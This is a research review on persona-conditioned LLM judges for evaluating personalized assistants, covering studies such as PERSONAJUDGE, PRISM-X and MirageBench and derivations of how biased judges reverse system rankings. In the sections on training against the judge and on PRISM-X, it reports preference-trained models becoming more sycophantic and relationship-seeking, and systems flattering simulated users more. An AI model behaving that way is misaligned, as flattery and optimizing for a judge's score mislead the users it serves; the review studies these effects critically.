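Zhong and colleagues tried something similar with GPT-5.1. They added short statements to the profile based on the respondent's own survey answers, for example that the user strongly values family. The homogenization rate rose from 81.4% to 93.3%. They suggest that the statements acted as further clues to the person's group. That is possible, since values and demographics are related, but as before, we can't tell without a measure of accuracy whether the predictions got better or worse.

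A more useful statement would describe what the user wants in a response, for example "I want specifications and I don't mind length". Such statements can be inferred from the user's choices.

### The person's own past judgments

Past judgments have the advantage of being the same kind of data the judge must predict. In *PERSONAJUDGE*, 32 trained annotators compared pairs of chatbot responses. They chose the more helpful response in one task and the more harmless one in the other, with 21 annotators on each task. Each annotator made 100 judgments per task and could answer "neutral". The software recorded clicks, scrolling and pauses. Afterwards, the annotators watched a replay of their own session and explained their decisions aloud.

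Four models then predicted 60 of each annotator's judgments per task, with one, two, four or eight of their other judgments as examples. The table shows accuracy averaged over all models and numbers of examples.

| What the judge knew about the annotator | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45.2% | 49.6% |
| Past judgments | 48.9% | 50.1% |
| Past judgments and interface records | 45.7% | 49.2% |
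| Past judgments and spoken reasons | 50.5% | 53.7% |
| All three | 46.9% | 51.0% |

The reasons helped most, probably because a language model can apply the annotator's stated criteria to a new pair. The interface records made predictions worse. A long pause might mean that the annotator was undecided or had been interrupted. The researchers tested only raw event logs, so a summary such as total reading time might work better.

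Accuracy levelled off after four examples. The researchers recommend Claude 3.5 Sonnet with eight judgments and reasons, which reached 58.1% on harmlessness and 55.8% on helpfulness, 9.9 and 5.8 points above the same model with no examples. Some of the average gain was specific to the annotator, since examples from a different annotator gave accuracy 2.8 and 4.4 points lower than the annotator's own. The models are now old, and current ones may benefit more from the same examples.

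Still, the judge didn't reliably beat a rule that always predicts the annotator's most frequent verdict. That rule can't be used to evaluate systems, because it returns the same verdict for every pair. But if a judge given a person's history is no more accurate than the rule, it has learned little about how that person distinguishes between responses.

People who often disagreed with the other annotators were especially hard to predict. The correlation between an annotator's rate of disagreement and the judge's accuracy was −0.46 on harmlessness and −0.68 on helpfulness. On helpfulness, accuracy was even more strongly correlated with how often an annotator chose "neutral" (−0.89). On the 20% to 23% of judgments where an annotator departed from the majority, the judge was right about 36% of the time. Always predicting the majority verdict would score 0% on these judgments, and guessing at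 random among three options would score 33%.

There are several likely reasons. Without examples, a model tends to give the common verdict, and a few examples have to outweigh that tendency. If an annotator dissents on a fifth of pairs, eight examples contain fewer than two dissents on average, and those may have different causes. Some dissent may also come from carelessness or a passing mood, which no judge could predict. The annotators never repeated their judgments, so it is unknown how much dissent this explains. The judge was most accurate for people with ordinary tastes, who least need a personalized verdict.

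*SenseJudge* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) converts a person's past judgments into written preferences. For each pair the person has judged, a language model writes a statement that could explain the choice. The judge then evaluates the same pairs under each statement, and the method keeps the set of statements whose majority vote best matches the person's choices. On new pairs, the judge gives one verdict per statement and takes the majority.

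Across four open models, this method raised accuracy to between 68% and 73%, which is 5.9 to 8.8 points higher than the same judge with no statements. These figures aren't comparable with those from *PERSONAJUDGE*, because Li and colleagues didn't allow ties. They also had only three annotators, and the comparison mixes the effect of knowing a person's preferences with the effect of taking several votes. The method does give the user something to read and correct, which a list of old choices doesn't.

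### Whether labels help once the judge has past answers

A demographic profile adds very little when the judge already has a person's past answers. In *Necessary for What?*, Wang, Shan and Ku (2026) gave eleven open-weight models eight earlier answers from each of about 2,500 Americans in two surveys, then added each person's 15-field demographic record. For the median model, the record lowered the squared error of individual predictions by 3% in the first survey and 1% in the second. GPT-4.1 and GPT-6.1 Terra, which they tested only on the first survey, gained about twice as much as the median open model.

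A label can also outweigh the person's own answers. Wang and colleagues paired each person's answers with another person's profile. People with incomes of $100,000 or more were actually 45 points more likely to own stocks or similar investments than people earning $30,000 to $50,000. In the median model's predictions, this gap was 51 points when people were grouped by the income in the prompt's profile, and 2 points when the same predictions were grouped by true income. The models followed the label and inferred almost nothing about wealth from the person's answers.

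The models had no indication that the profiles were false, and a regression given the same mismatched profiles also followed the labels. But the regression made more use of the answers. When the researchers sorted people by their true attributes, the regression recovered 27% of the real differences between groups, compared with 12% for the median model. A judge that reads the retired man's technical choices next to "retired, 68" could also give the label too much weight relative to his choices, even though the label is correct.

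Labels are more useful for comparing groups. With past answers alone, the median model reproduced 23% of the real group differences in the Pew survey, and with the correct record it reproduced 42%. An evaluator comparing how well a system serves older and younger users may therefore have reason to include age, even if it hardly improves predictions for individual users.

### An order for adding information

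Telling the judge more about a user also makes the user easier to identify. Wang and colleagues counted how many people in their Pew sample had a unique combination of facts in the public survey file. Four demographic fields singled out 0.1% of them, eight past answers singled out 18%, and all twelve together singled out 90%. Shortening the profile therefore protects people much less than it seems to if the prompt also includes their answers. If the judge runs on another company's servers, that company receives both the profile and the answers.

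The evidence supports adding inputs in the order below and keeping each one only if it makes the judge more accurate at predicting held-out judgments.

1. Run the judge with no persona. This takes no time from users and discloses nothing about them, and it gives every later step a score to beat.
2. Add four to eight of the person's past judgments, on responses like those under evaluation. In *PERSONAJUDGE*, a judgment took just under a minute, so eight would take less than eight minutes. Leave out the demographics at this stage, since the combination is what makes most people identifiable.
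3. Add reasons for those judgments if accuracy is still too low. Each explanation took about five minutes, which brings eight explained judgments to roughly 45 to 50 minutes, nearly as long as a whole PRISM-X session. Four would take half that and may do almost as well. Spoken explanations can reveal private matters, so the evaluator should check transcripts before they go into a prompt. Preferences that a model infers from the choices avoid the explanations, but *SenseJudge* drew on ten judged pairs in each of eight topics, which would take over an hour at the same pace.
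4. Ask for a short statement of what the person wants from a response. It takes little time and the person controls what it discloses, though nobody has shown that it improves on past judgments.
5. Add earlier conversations only with the person's consent. They take no new effort from the user, but they may mention health, money or other people, and their benefit to a judge is unproven.
6. Add demographic labels last and one at a time. Where the aim is to compare groups, the label that defines the comparison is usually enough. When Wang and colleagues removed fields from the profile, the models reproduced 8 to 14 points fewer of the differences defined by a removed field, and at most 2.5 points fewer of the others. A study that doesn't compare religious groups has little reason to tell the judge anyone's religion.

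## How a distorted judge changes which system wins

An evaluator comparing two personalized systems may accept a judge that is wrong about some users, as long as the better system still wins. If the judge's mistakes are unrelated to how the systems answer, even a poor judge will rank them correctly given enough users. But if the judge makes the same mistake about a whole group, the worse system can win even though the judge is right about most people.

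### How the worse system can win

In this illustrative example, 60 of 100 users prefer responses in style A and 40 prefer style B. System P answers everyone in style A, so it suits 60 users. System I infers each user's taste correctly 80% of the time. It gives A to 48 of the 60 users who want A and B to 32 of the 40 who want B, so it suits 80 users.

Suppose the judge predicts that every member of the group prefers A. It then approves every response in style A and rejects the rest, so System P scores 100%. System I scores 56% because it gave A to 56 users, 48 who wanted it and 8 who didn't. The judge counts those 8 responses as successes and the 32 B responses that went to users who wanted B as failures. An otherwise accurate judge that is given only the user's group and must pick one response per user would produce the same scores.

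Calibrating the judge to the group doesn't fix the ranking. If the judge correctly gives each member a 60% chance of preferring A, system P scores 60%, its true score. System I scores 0.56 × 60% + 0.44 × 40%, or 51.2%, although it gives 80% of users the style they prefer. The score is too low because the judge treats system I's choices as unrelated to the users' tastes. Among users who got A from system I, 86% wanted it, but the judge estimates 60%. Among those who got B, 73% wanted it, but the judge estimates 40%. Even a perfect system that gave all 100 users their preferred style would score only 52% and lose to system P. Drawing a simulated taste for each user at 60/40 odds would restore the variety within the group, but it wouldn't change the expected scores.

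*UXBench Pro* (Hong, Lei and colleagues, 2026) shows that a judge's verdicts can change with what it knows about the user. Seven assistants answered 1,000 requests based on the logs of a Chinese AI assistant, once with a short profile of the user and once without. The judge was a model trained on pairs of responses to the same message, on the assumption that a regenerated response suits the user better than the earlier one. It preferred the unpersonalized response in 62.5% of comparisons when it didn't have the profile, and in 54.8% when it did. Giving the judge a scrambled profile removed 57% of this change, so more than half of it depended on having the right profile for the user. The users themselves never judged these comparisons, so the experiment can't show which figure is closer to their own preferences.

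A complete reversal has also occurred with real systems. In PRISM-X, the simulated judges that read participants' conversations swapped the top two systems. Kirk and colleagues had found only a narrow gap between those two systems among the participants themselves.

### Why independent errors keep the order

Now suppose that the judge predicts each user's taste correctly with probability q, and that its errors are independent of what the systems do. A system with true score s gets credit in two cases. Either it suited the user and the judge was right, which happens with probability qs, or it didn't suit the user and the judge was wrong, with probability (1 − q)(1 − s). Adding these gives the measured score:

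(1 − q) + (2q − 1)s

At q = 0.7, system P's 60% becomes 54% and system I's 80% becomes 62%. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 8, but system I still wins, as it does for any q above 0.5.

The table compares the judges on the same two systems. In the last row, the judge predicts the majority's taste better than the minority's, as might happen if a weak version of the stereotype influenced it.

| Judge | Users it predicts correctly | P's score | I's score |
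|---|---|---|---|
| The users themselves | 100% | 60% | 80% |
| Predicts A for everyone | 60% | 100% | 56% |
| Gives everyone a 60% chance of preferring A | 60%, taking the likelier style | 60% | 51.2% |
| Makes independent errors, q = 0.6 | 60% | 52% | 56% |
| Makes independent errors, q = 0.7 | 70% | 54% | 62% |
| Correct for 95% of those who prefer A and 60% of those who prefer B | 81% | 73% | 68.6% |

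The judge that is right about 81% of users ranks the wrong system first, while the judge that is right about only 60%, but whose errors are independent, ranks the right one first. Even a judge that was right about everyone who prefers A would have to be right about more than 69% of those who prefer B for B to come out ahead. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether the ranking is correct.

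*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) gives the general rule. A judge's net error for a system is the number of responses it wrongly approves minus the number it wrongly rejects. The error in the measured gap between two systems is the net error for one minus the net error for the other. The judge that predicts A for everyone wrongly approves 40 of P's responses and wrongly rejects none, a net error of +40. For I, it wrongly approves 8 and wrongly rejects 32, a net error of −24. The difference is 64 points, which turns P's 20-point deficit into a 44-point lead.

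This effect has been measured outside personalization. Crayton used an automatic scorer to detect whether models made unsupported claims about nonexistent cities, films and scientists. The scorer agreed with a reference rater, itself a language model, on 92% of 288 responses. But it wrongly flagged between 3% and 33% of the responses that the rater marked as free of such claims, depending on how the user's prompt was worded. That spread could be due to chance, given the small sample. On 300 matched cases, the scorer measured a 9.3-point difference between two prompts, while the reference rater measured 2.3. This 7-point overstatement is harder to attribute to chance, since its 95% interval ran from 1.3 to 12.8.

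A judge can also be much better at grading one system than another. The multiplier 2q − 1 in the formula is a special case of a standard measure of test quality, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information. Fiedler (2026) calculated this measure in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* for judges that graded answers to biology questions. Mistral Large scored 0.38 on answers from one model and 0.09 on answers from another. In the example above, the judge that predicts A for everyone scores 0 on P, because it approves everything P does, and 0.2 on I. The formula still holds for each system separately, but when the multipliers differ, the judge's ranking of the systems may not match the true one.

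### More users and more judges

If the judge's errors are independent, an evaluator can compensate for a weak judge by adding users. If the users gave their own verdicts, about 40 would be enough for the expected gap between P and I to exceed its 95% margin of error. With the judge that is right 70% of the time, the evaluator needs about 260.

If the judge makes the same error for the whole group, adding users only makes the wrong answer look more certain. When the judge predicts A for everyone, P's measured lead over I is 44 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 34 to 54 for 100 users and 43 to 45 for 10,000. The interval covers only the uncertainty from sampling users, so it doesn't include the judge's error.

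Adding judges may not help much either, because language models tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide how pairs of sentences relate logically, and counted an error whenever a model departed from the majority of 100 people. If k judges have an average correlation of φ between their errors, they are worth this many independent judges:

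k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

In one dataset φ was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. As more judges are added, this number approaches 1/φ, so no number of similarly correlated judges would be equivalent to more than about 2.6 independent ones. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that a panel of ten was equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges, and that changing the model family, the prompt style or the training seed did not eliminate the shared errors.

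These panels had no personas. Zhang and colleagues studied a closer case, in which five models and three people decided which facts about a user should affect the answer to a request. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.60 among the models, 0.43 among the people, and only 0.30 between models and people. Each person marked about 20% of the facts as relevant, while the models marked 40% to 60%. A majority vote among those models would be decisive but would still count far too many facts as relevant.

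### Systems that share the judge's assumptions

The formula assumes that the judge's errors are independent of the system's. They may not be if both are language models that associate the same tastes with the same labels. Suppose a judge and a system are each right about 80% of users, but always make the same guess. The system then scores 100%. A better system that is right about 90% of users, with errors independent of the judge's, scores only 74%.

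That example is a derivation, but researchers have measured parts of the mechanism. *Reading Between the Prompts* found that models rely on stereotypical cues in conversation to infer a user's demographics, and that for some groups the inference persists even when the user states a different identity. As judges, models also seem to reward their own habits. Zhang and colleagues found that the models that most often mention a user's traits when they write responses also give the largest bonus to such mentions when they judge (a rank correlation of 0.90). This result covers only five models, so it is suggestive at best. It also concerns mentioning a trait, which is a surface habit rather than a stereotype about what the user wants.

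Some judges give higher scores to responses that seem personalized, even when the system knows nothing about the user. In *APM*, Spohn, Girrbach and Akata (2026) told a Qwen model to act as if it knew the user well but gave it no information about the user. A judge of personalization scored its responses 1.78 on average, compared with 0.81 for generic ones. In the human ratings collected by Zhang and colleagues, people rated 54.6% of personalized responses no better than the generic alternative, and their average rating was lower than that of every model judge. So a distorted judge can favour the uniform system, as in the example of P and I, but it can also favour a system whose personalization is easy to see, whether or not the user wants it.

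Spohn and colleagues designed a benchmark in which systems gain nothing by relying on shared stereotypes. Each simulated user has a writing style, such as enthusiastic, and a hidden random table determines which kind of response users with that style want. Enthusiastic users might want persuasive responses in one run and the opposite in another. The judge only rates how persuasive a response is, and the benchmark then counts that rating positively or negatively according to the table. If a system ignores the user, the positive and negative cases cancel, so its expected score is zero however biased the judge is. A system can do better only by learning the table from training feedback and recognizing the user's style. The best method tested, running on a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, did better than the unpersonalized version for 1.79 times as many users as it did worse.

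The random table removes the advantage of a shared stereotype, but also any connection with what real people want. The benchmark can show that a system is able to learn preferences, but not whether its responses would please real enthusiastic users.

### The users who count least

The credit a system gets for matching a user's taste depends on how well the judge predicts that taste. Suppose that for users who prefer B, the judge predicts B with probability b. If a system switches one of these users from A to B, its expected credit for that user changes from 1 − b to b, a gain of 2b − 1. For the judge in the last row of the table, the gain is 0.2 for a user who prefers B and 0.9 for one who prefers A. Serving a minority user well therefore counts less than a quarter as much as serving a majority user well. If b is below 0.5, serving a minority user well lowers the system's expected score.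 Under the judge that predicts A for everyone, a system loses a full point each time it switches a user who prefers B from A to B.

These weights are derived, but *PERSONAJUDGE* provides some direct evidence for the low accuracy they are based on. Its judge did little better than guessing when an annotator disagreed with the majority.

A pooled score also weights each group by its size. In the comparisons by Hong and colleagues, the judge that saw the true profile preferred the personalized response for 62.8% of users who often rate responses and 61.3% of those who are mostly critical, but for only 39.5% of users who never rate responses and 38.1% of those who seldom do. These last two groups made up 65.6% of the population, so personalization lost overall, at 45.2%. Weighting all five groups equally gives 49.9%, nearly a tie. A developer who saw only one of these overall figures would miss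 that personalization appeared to help some users and harm others. All of these percentages also depend on the judge being equally accurate for each group.

### Training against the judge

Developers also use judges' scores to choose between versions of a system or as the reward in training. A distorted judge's errors then affect how the system develops, as well as how good it appears.

The calibrated 60/40 judge scores every response in style A at 0.6 and every response in style B at 0.4, regardless of who receives it, so a system maximizes its score by giving everyone A. If a developer trains I against this judge, it can end up giving everyone A, as P does. Its measured score then rises from 51.2% to 60%, while the share of users it actually suits falls from 80% to 60%.

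A milder distortion can have the same result. Take the judge that is right about 95% of users who prefer A and 60% of those who prefer B, and assume that its errors are otherwise unrelated to the system's. Let p be the system's estimate of the probability that a user prefers B. Giving B earns more than giving A only if:

p(2b − 1) > (1 − p)(2a − 1)

Here a is the judge's accuracy for users who prefer A. With a = 0.95 and b = 0.6, the system should give B only when p is above 82%. If users supplied the reward themselves, the threshold would be 50%. In the original example, 73% of the users that system I identifies as preferring B really do prefer it. That is high enough to justify giving them B, but it is below the judge's threshold, so training would again teach the system to give everyone A. A system with much better information about its users could still learn to give some of them B.

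The collapse to one style is a theoretical result, but experiments do show that training tends to amplify whatever earns a reward. In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues compared models further trained on people's preferences with models that weren't. On ten-point scales, the trained models scored 0.50 higher on sycophancy, 0.63 higher on seeking a relationship with the user and 0.46 higher on giving specific content. Participants gave higher ratings to responses with each of these traits. The training preferences came from real people, so the result doesn't measure the effect of training with a persona-conditioned judge. It does suggest that such a judge's preference for the group prototype would become stronger in the trained system.

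### Test sets with typical and atypical users

The distortion does not show if the test users all fit the stereotype. The table takes the judge that predicts A for everyone and splits its scores in the original example by what users actually prefer.

| Users | P, true score | P, judge's score | I, true score | I, judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 who prefer A | 100% | 100% | 80% | 80% |
| 40 who prefer B | 0% | 100% | 80% | 20% |

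The judge's scores are perfect for the first group but reverse the order completely for the second. An evaluator who validated the judge only on the first group would have no reason to doubt it. In the phone example, a test set would therefore need both retired people who want the processor comparison and retired people who want the simple recommendation, and the evaluator would have to report the judge's accuracy separately for each.

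Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) built such a test set, MirageBench, in *The Personalization Mirage*. It has 150 artificial personas, of which 50 fit common stereotypes about their occupation or demographic group, 50 defy them and 50 are neutral. Each persona has a 15-attribute profile, but the system is given only three short messages. In his messages, one atypical persona, a male kindergarten teacher who knits and lifts weights competitively, mentions a pupil who learned to tie shoes, a scarf he knitted for his girlfriend and a 500-pound deadlift.

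Twelve models then did six tasks for each persona, such as choosing a birthday gift or describing the user's home. Claude Opus 4.7 extracted every claim about the user and classified it as stated in the messages, reasonably inferred from them, a stereotype, or an invention. The last two count as over-inference. For example, telling a software engineer that their apartment had a modern and functional design was a stereotype. A human annotator labelled 400 of the claims without seeing Claude's labels, and agreed with Claude 95% of the time on whether a claim was over-inference.

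Over-inference made up 44.8% of claims about stereotypical personas, 43.9% about neutral ones and 37.0% about counter-stereotypical ones. All twelve models made fewer unsupported claims about the counter-stereotypical group than about the stereotypical one, and stereotypes accounted for about two-thirds of the difference. A likely reason is that the counter-stereotypical personas' messages contain less to build a stereotype on. For example, it is harder to guess the rest of the teacher's life from his job once he has mentioned the deadlift.

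The lower rate doesn't mean that the models served atypical users better. A claim counts as over-inference if the messages don't support it, even if it is true, and a stereotype is more likely to be true of someone who fits it. MirageBench also tests what systems say about users, whereas a judge has to predict what users prefer. Its design is useful here because the average over-inference rate of about 42% would have hidden a difference that every model showed.

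The personas limit the design. A language model wrote 72 of the 150, and it was told to give the atypical ones attributes that defy expectations for their occupation. Those attributes therefore reflect what a model would label unusual. A real person may be typical in most respects and differ only in the one that matters for a particular response, like the retired man whose profile fits the stereotype but who wants technical detail. The equal thirds also don't match any real population, so an overall score doesn't estimate how a system would do with its actual users. Most importantly for testing a judge, the personas have no real preferences between responses. If a model supplied those preferences, it could introduce the same stereotype the test is supposed to detect.

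An evaluator can instead find atypical users among real people whose judgments differ from their group's majority. But a single unusual choice may be a slip, and a judge that correctly predicted the person's usual taste would then be marked wrong. To avoid this, the evaluator should use one set of judgments to decide who is atypical and a separate set from the same people to test the judge.

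## Checking the judge against the people it stands for

The only way to check whether a judge predicts users' verdicts correctly is to compare its predictions with the users' own verdicts. Collecting those for every response would make the judge unnecessary, but a sample is enough to test it before relying on its scores.

1. Recruit users like those the systems will serve. Have each of them judge responses from the systems under comparison, in random order and without knowing which system wrote which.
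2. Have the same users judge some of the responses again later.
3. Give the judge the same responses and each user's persona, and repeat every comparison with the responses in a different order.
4. Score several simple baselines on the same judgments.
5. Report separately how well the judge predicts individual users, groups of users and the ranking of the systems.

Hong and colleagues follow a version of this procedure. They used real users' feedback and behaviour to test both their judge and their simulated user, with a separate test set for each, before using them to score assistants. Feedback from a product's logs is easy to collect, but it comes only from people who choose to give it, and most users in their sample rarely or never did.

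### How well users agree with themselves

If a user prefers answer A today and answer B next month, no judge can match both verdicts. The evaluator therefore needs to know how often users repeat their own verdicts before deciding whether a judge's accuracy is low.

Suppose that each user has a stable preference between two responses and reports it correctly with probability p, independently each time. Two reports from the same user then agree with probability:

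p² + (1 − p)²

If users repeat their verdict 75% of the time, a single report matches their stable preference about 85% of the time. A judge that knew every stable preference would therefore agree with users more often than they agree with themselves. Self-consistency is a realistic target for a judge, but it isn't a strict limit. The 75% is close to the self-agreement rate that Xu and Jurgens cite for annotators.

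The result depends on how long the evaluator waits before asking users again. Users may remember their answers after a few minutes, and their tastes may change over a year. Some wishes are fairly stable. When Kirk and colleagues showed participants what they had written two years earlier about how an AI should behave, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. However, 47% still chose to edit their statements, and agreeing with one's own statement is easier than repeating a judgment from scratch.

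The judge's consistency should also be checked against that of the people it simulates. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) found large inconsistencies in the preferences that models report when the form of the question changes. It argues that the test should be whether a model contradicts itself more than the people it stands in for do.

### Baselines the judge has to beat

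An accuracy of 65% may be impressive or worthless, depending on what a trivial rule would achieve on the same judgments.

| Baseline | What the judge shows by beating it |
|---|---|
| The most common verdict across all users | It does more than follow the overall favourite |
| The same judge without a persona | The persona helps |
| The same judge with another user's persona | The right persona helps, beyond the effect of a longer prompt |
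| The user's own most common verdict | It can tell which responses this user likes |
| The majority verdict of other users on the same responses | It knows something about the user that the crowd's opinion doesn't reveal |

*PERSONAJUDGE* is a good example to follow because it tested its judge against all of these baselines. Given an annotator's past judgments, the judge did better than the most common verdict across all annotators. It did 1.9 points worse than each annotator's own most common verdict on harmlessness and 4.2 points better on helpfulness, but neither difference was statistically significant.

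The same study suggests that validating a judge for a person on one task doesn't validate it for that person on other tasks. Ten annotators did both tasks, and the judge's accuracy for them on one barely predicted its accuracy on the other (r = 0.18), though ten people are too few to settle the question. Each annotator's accuracy figure is also based on only 60 test judgments, which gives a margin of error of about 13 points, so part of the spread between annotators, from 39% to 66% on helpfulness, is probably noise.

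### Why one accuracy figure isn't enough

Two judges with the same accuracy can make very different mistakes. In an invented example, 60 of 100 retired users and 40 of 100 young users prefer a plain phone recommendation to a technical comparison.

| | Correct choices | Retired users who prefer the plain answer | Young users who prefer the plain answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The users themselves | – | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
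| Judge with random errors | 65% | 53% | 47% | 6 points |
| Judge that leans on group prototypes | 65% | 89% | 11% | 78 points |

The judge with random errors is right for 65% of users, whatever they prefer. The judge that relies on prototypes is right for 95% of the users who share their group's majority taste and only 20% of those who don't. An evaluator can tell the two apart by the shares they predict for each group, but not by individual accuracy. Forced choices can widen the gap between groups even when a judge uses its information well, so the evaluator should also calculate those shares from the judge's stated probabilities.

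Accuracy can also differ between groups. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria who did simulated customer-service tasks with an AI agent. The simulated users were the worst substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and of Indian English, which an average over all participants would have hidden.

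The evaluator should check the judge's ranking of systems separately from its accuracy on individual users, because either can be right when the other is wrong. The evaluator should report the users' margin between each pair of systems, with its uncertainty, next to the judge's. If the users show no clear preference between two systems, a judge that reverses their order has not clearly made a mistake.

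### An early test, and what certainty selects

Dong and colleagues compared judges with real people in 2024. In 72.8% of PRISM comparisons, GPT-4 picked the response the participant had rated higher, and on 63.5% of OpinionQA questions it picked the answer the respondent had given. Guessing would give 50% on both, and the PRISM test left out near-ties. These percentages come from models that are now obsolete.

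Much of the PRISM accuracy didn't depend on the persona. Without one, accuracy was still 68.5% on PRISM and 57.5% on OpinionQA, so the demographic facts added about 4 and 6 points. (Dong and colleagues attribute this comparison to another model, Command R+, but the figures with a persona are the ones they report for GPT-4.)

The study mainly proposed trusting the judge only when its stated certainty is high. When GPT-4's stated certainty was above 80, its accuracy rose to 90.8% on PRISM and 80.4% on OpinionQA. But only about 12% and 16% of cases met that threshold, and accuracy on the rest was 70.3% and 60.2%.

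The certainty threshold didn't work for other models. GPT-3.5 met it on about 97% of the OpinionQA questions and was right on about 57% of those. Command R+ met it on two questions out of 3,015.

Certainty also meant different things in the two datasets. When Dong and colleagues cut the persona down to the person's religion, the number of high-certainty cases on OpinionQA fell from 480 to 10. On PRISM it fell only from 120 to 92, and GPT-4 still judged 88% of those 92 cases correctly. Dong and colleagues explain that one PRISM response was often clearly better than the other, no matter who was asking. So on PRISM the certainty threshold mostly selected easy comparisons, where a personalized judge is least needed.

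On OpinionQA, the judge's certainty did depend on the persona, so selecting judgments by certainty might favor users who fit the group prototype. The judge could be certain about profiles whose facts all fit the same stereotype and uncertain about mixed ones, though it can't tell which of two people with the same profile is the unusual one.

Suppose 50 users have profiles that fit a stereotype, and 45 of them prefer a plain answer to a technical one. Another 50 have mixed profiles, and 25 of them prefer the plain answer. If the judge is certain only about the stereotypical profiles and a threshold drops the other cases, the judge is right about 90% of the users who remain. But they include only 5 of the 30 users who want the technical answer. A system that gives everyone the plain answer suits 70% of all users but 90% of those who remain, so the threshold would inflate the system's score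 even if the remaining users gave the verdicts themselves.

Neither Dong and colleagues nor the later studies discussed here tested whether this happens. An evaluator who has the users' verdicts can easily check by comparing how often users above and below the threshold share their group's majority preference, and by counting how many users from each group remain.

### Strangers as a standard of comparison

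Dong and colleagues also had 30 American crowdworkers do the judge's task on 300 OpinionQA cases, with three workers per case. The three workers' majority vote matched the real respondent 63.3% of the time, compared with 62.3% for GPT-4 and 59.6% for a single worker.

GPT-4 was right in 79.2% of the 48 cases where it was certain, and the workers were right in 71.4% of the 42 cases where they were certain. The difference is smaller than its standard error, and the model and the workers were certain about different cases, so these results are weak support for Dong and colleagues' conclusion that the model surpasses people on high-certainty cases. It is safer to conclude that the model and the workers were about equally poor at predicting the respondents.

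This matters because researchers often validate judges against people who don't know the users. *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (2026) reports that its judge agreed with the majority of its annotators in 90% of comparisons. The annotators, nine computer science graduate students, worked from the same profiles as the judge. Their agreement shows that the judge and the students read the profiles in the same way, but both could still be wrong about the user. The crowdworkers in the 2024 study were wrong about more than a third of the respondents.

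### PRISM-X: the same people, two years later

The PRISM-X experiment by Kirk and colleagues is the most thorough comparison of simulated and real users in personalized evaluation. The 530 returning participants came from 52 countries, and each of them compared four systems without knowing which was which:

- an ordinary Llama model with 8 billion parameters
- the same model after further training on the pooled preferences of all PRISM participants
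- the same model after further training that also learned a separate representation of each participant's preferences
- a Llama model with a description of the participant in its prompt

Each participant discussed four topics: anything they liked, their values, a controversial issue and their emotional wellbeing. They sent the same opening message to all four systems, continued the four conversations for at least two minutes, and then ranked and rated them.

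On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the individually trained model 5.8 points above the ordinary one and the model trained on pooled preferences 4.3 points above it. They rated the model with a description in its prompt 3.6 points below the ordinary one. The 1.5-point gap between the top two was statistically significant, but their rankings didn't differ significantly.

GPT-4o then simulated each participant, either by ranking the participant's own conversations or by holding new ones. Kirk and colleagues compared the results on 1,855 matched trials, each consisting of one person's ranking on one topic. To measure self-consistency, they turned each participant's ratings into a ranking and compared it with the ranking the participant gave in the same trial.

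| Source of the ranking | Correlation with human scores for the four systems | Favourite matched | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, reading the participant's conversations | 0.99 | 40.1% | 0.22 |
| GPT-4o, holding its own conversations | 0.98 | 32.3% | 0.11 |
| The participant's own ratings | – | 68.8% | 0.57 |
| Guessing | – | 25% | 0 |

Kendall's τ is the share of the six pairs of systems that the two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite order. A τ of 0.22 means the simulator ordered about 61% of pairs as the participant did, compared with about 78% for the participant's own ratings.

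The individual results look weaker still against a simple baseline. The published odds imply that participants ranked the individually trained model first in roughly a third of trials, so always naming that model as the favourite would be about as accurate as the simulated user that held its own conversations. That simulator had a harder task, though, because it judged conversations the participant had never seen.

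The ceiling of 68.8% is uncertain. If the errors in a participant's two reports are independent and spread evenly over the other three systems, a judge that always picked the true favourite would match the ranking about 82% of the time. But the two reports came from the same sitting, so they probably share some errors and may agree more than judgments made weeks apart would. Among other measures, the favourite by rating matched the favourite by willingness to pay in 72.3% of cases, but behavioural measures, such as which system the participant wrote to first, matched the stated favourite in only 30% to 39%.

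### How a correlation of 0.99 can hide so many errors

Averaging over almost two thousand trials largely cancels individual errors, provided they don't favour a particular system. The correlation is also easy to achieve because it covers only four systems and most of the gaps between them are large. A simulator only has to reproduce people's preference for the two further-trained models over the others.

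It could have learned this without knowing anything about individuals. The further-trained models wrote longer responses, and people and simulators rewarded length to a similar degree. They also gave similar weight to sycophancy, specific content and clear opinions. They differed on relationship-seeking, where a system presents itself as a friend. An extra point of relationship-seeking on a ten-point scale raised the odds that a participant would rank a system first by 12%, but had almost no effect on the simulated users who held their own conversations.

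GPT-4o reversed the top two systems when it read the participants' conversations, but this is weak evidence against the simulator because the participants' own rankings didn't clearly separate the two. Still, the comparison between these systems is the one that shows what individual preferences add to pooled ones, which is what a developer of personalized systems most wants to know. The 0.99 gives almost no information about how well the simulator can answer that question.

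Position accounts for some of the individual errors. Kirk and colleagues shuffled the order of the systems, so each position should have received about 25% of first places.

| Ranked first | Shown first | Shown last |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 24.1% | 28.6% |
| GPT-4o, reading the participant's conversations | 33.8% | 15.0% |
| GPT-4o, holding its own conversations | 44.9% | 7.2% |

Shuffling keeps this bias from favouring any system on average, but the bias still makes individual predictions worse. An evaluator can reduce the effect by averaging several rankings collected in different orders.

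The simulated users' conversations were also much less varied than the participants' on all four topics. The simulated users chose general policy debates such as remote work and universal basic income. Only the participants raised certain subjects, including abortion, immigration to Britain and events after the model's training data ended. The gap in variety was largest on emotional wellbeing, where the participants' conversations differed the most. The simulated users also tended to recite their personas. They scored 3.6 on a ten-point scale for repeating demographic details and stated preferences, compared with 1.4 for the participants.

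The systems responded to simulated users with answers that were 1.25 points more opinionated and 0.41 points more sycophantic, on ten-point scales, than their answers to real users. An evaluation with simulated users can therefore go wrong before any judging begins, because it measures behaviour that real users wouldn't have prompted.

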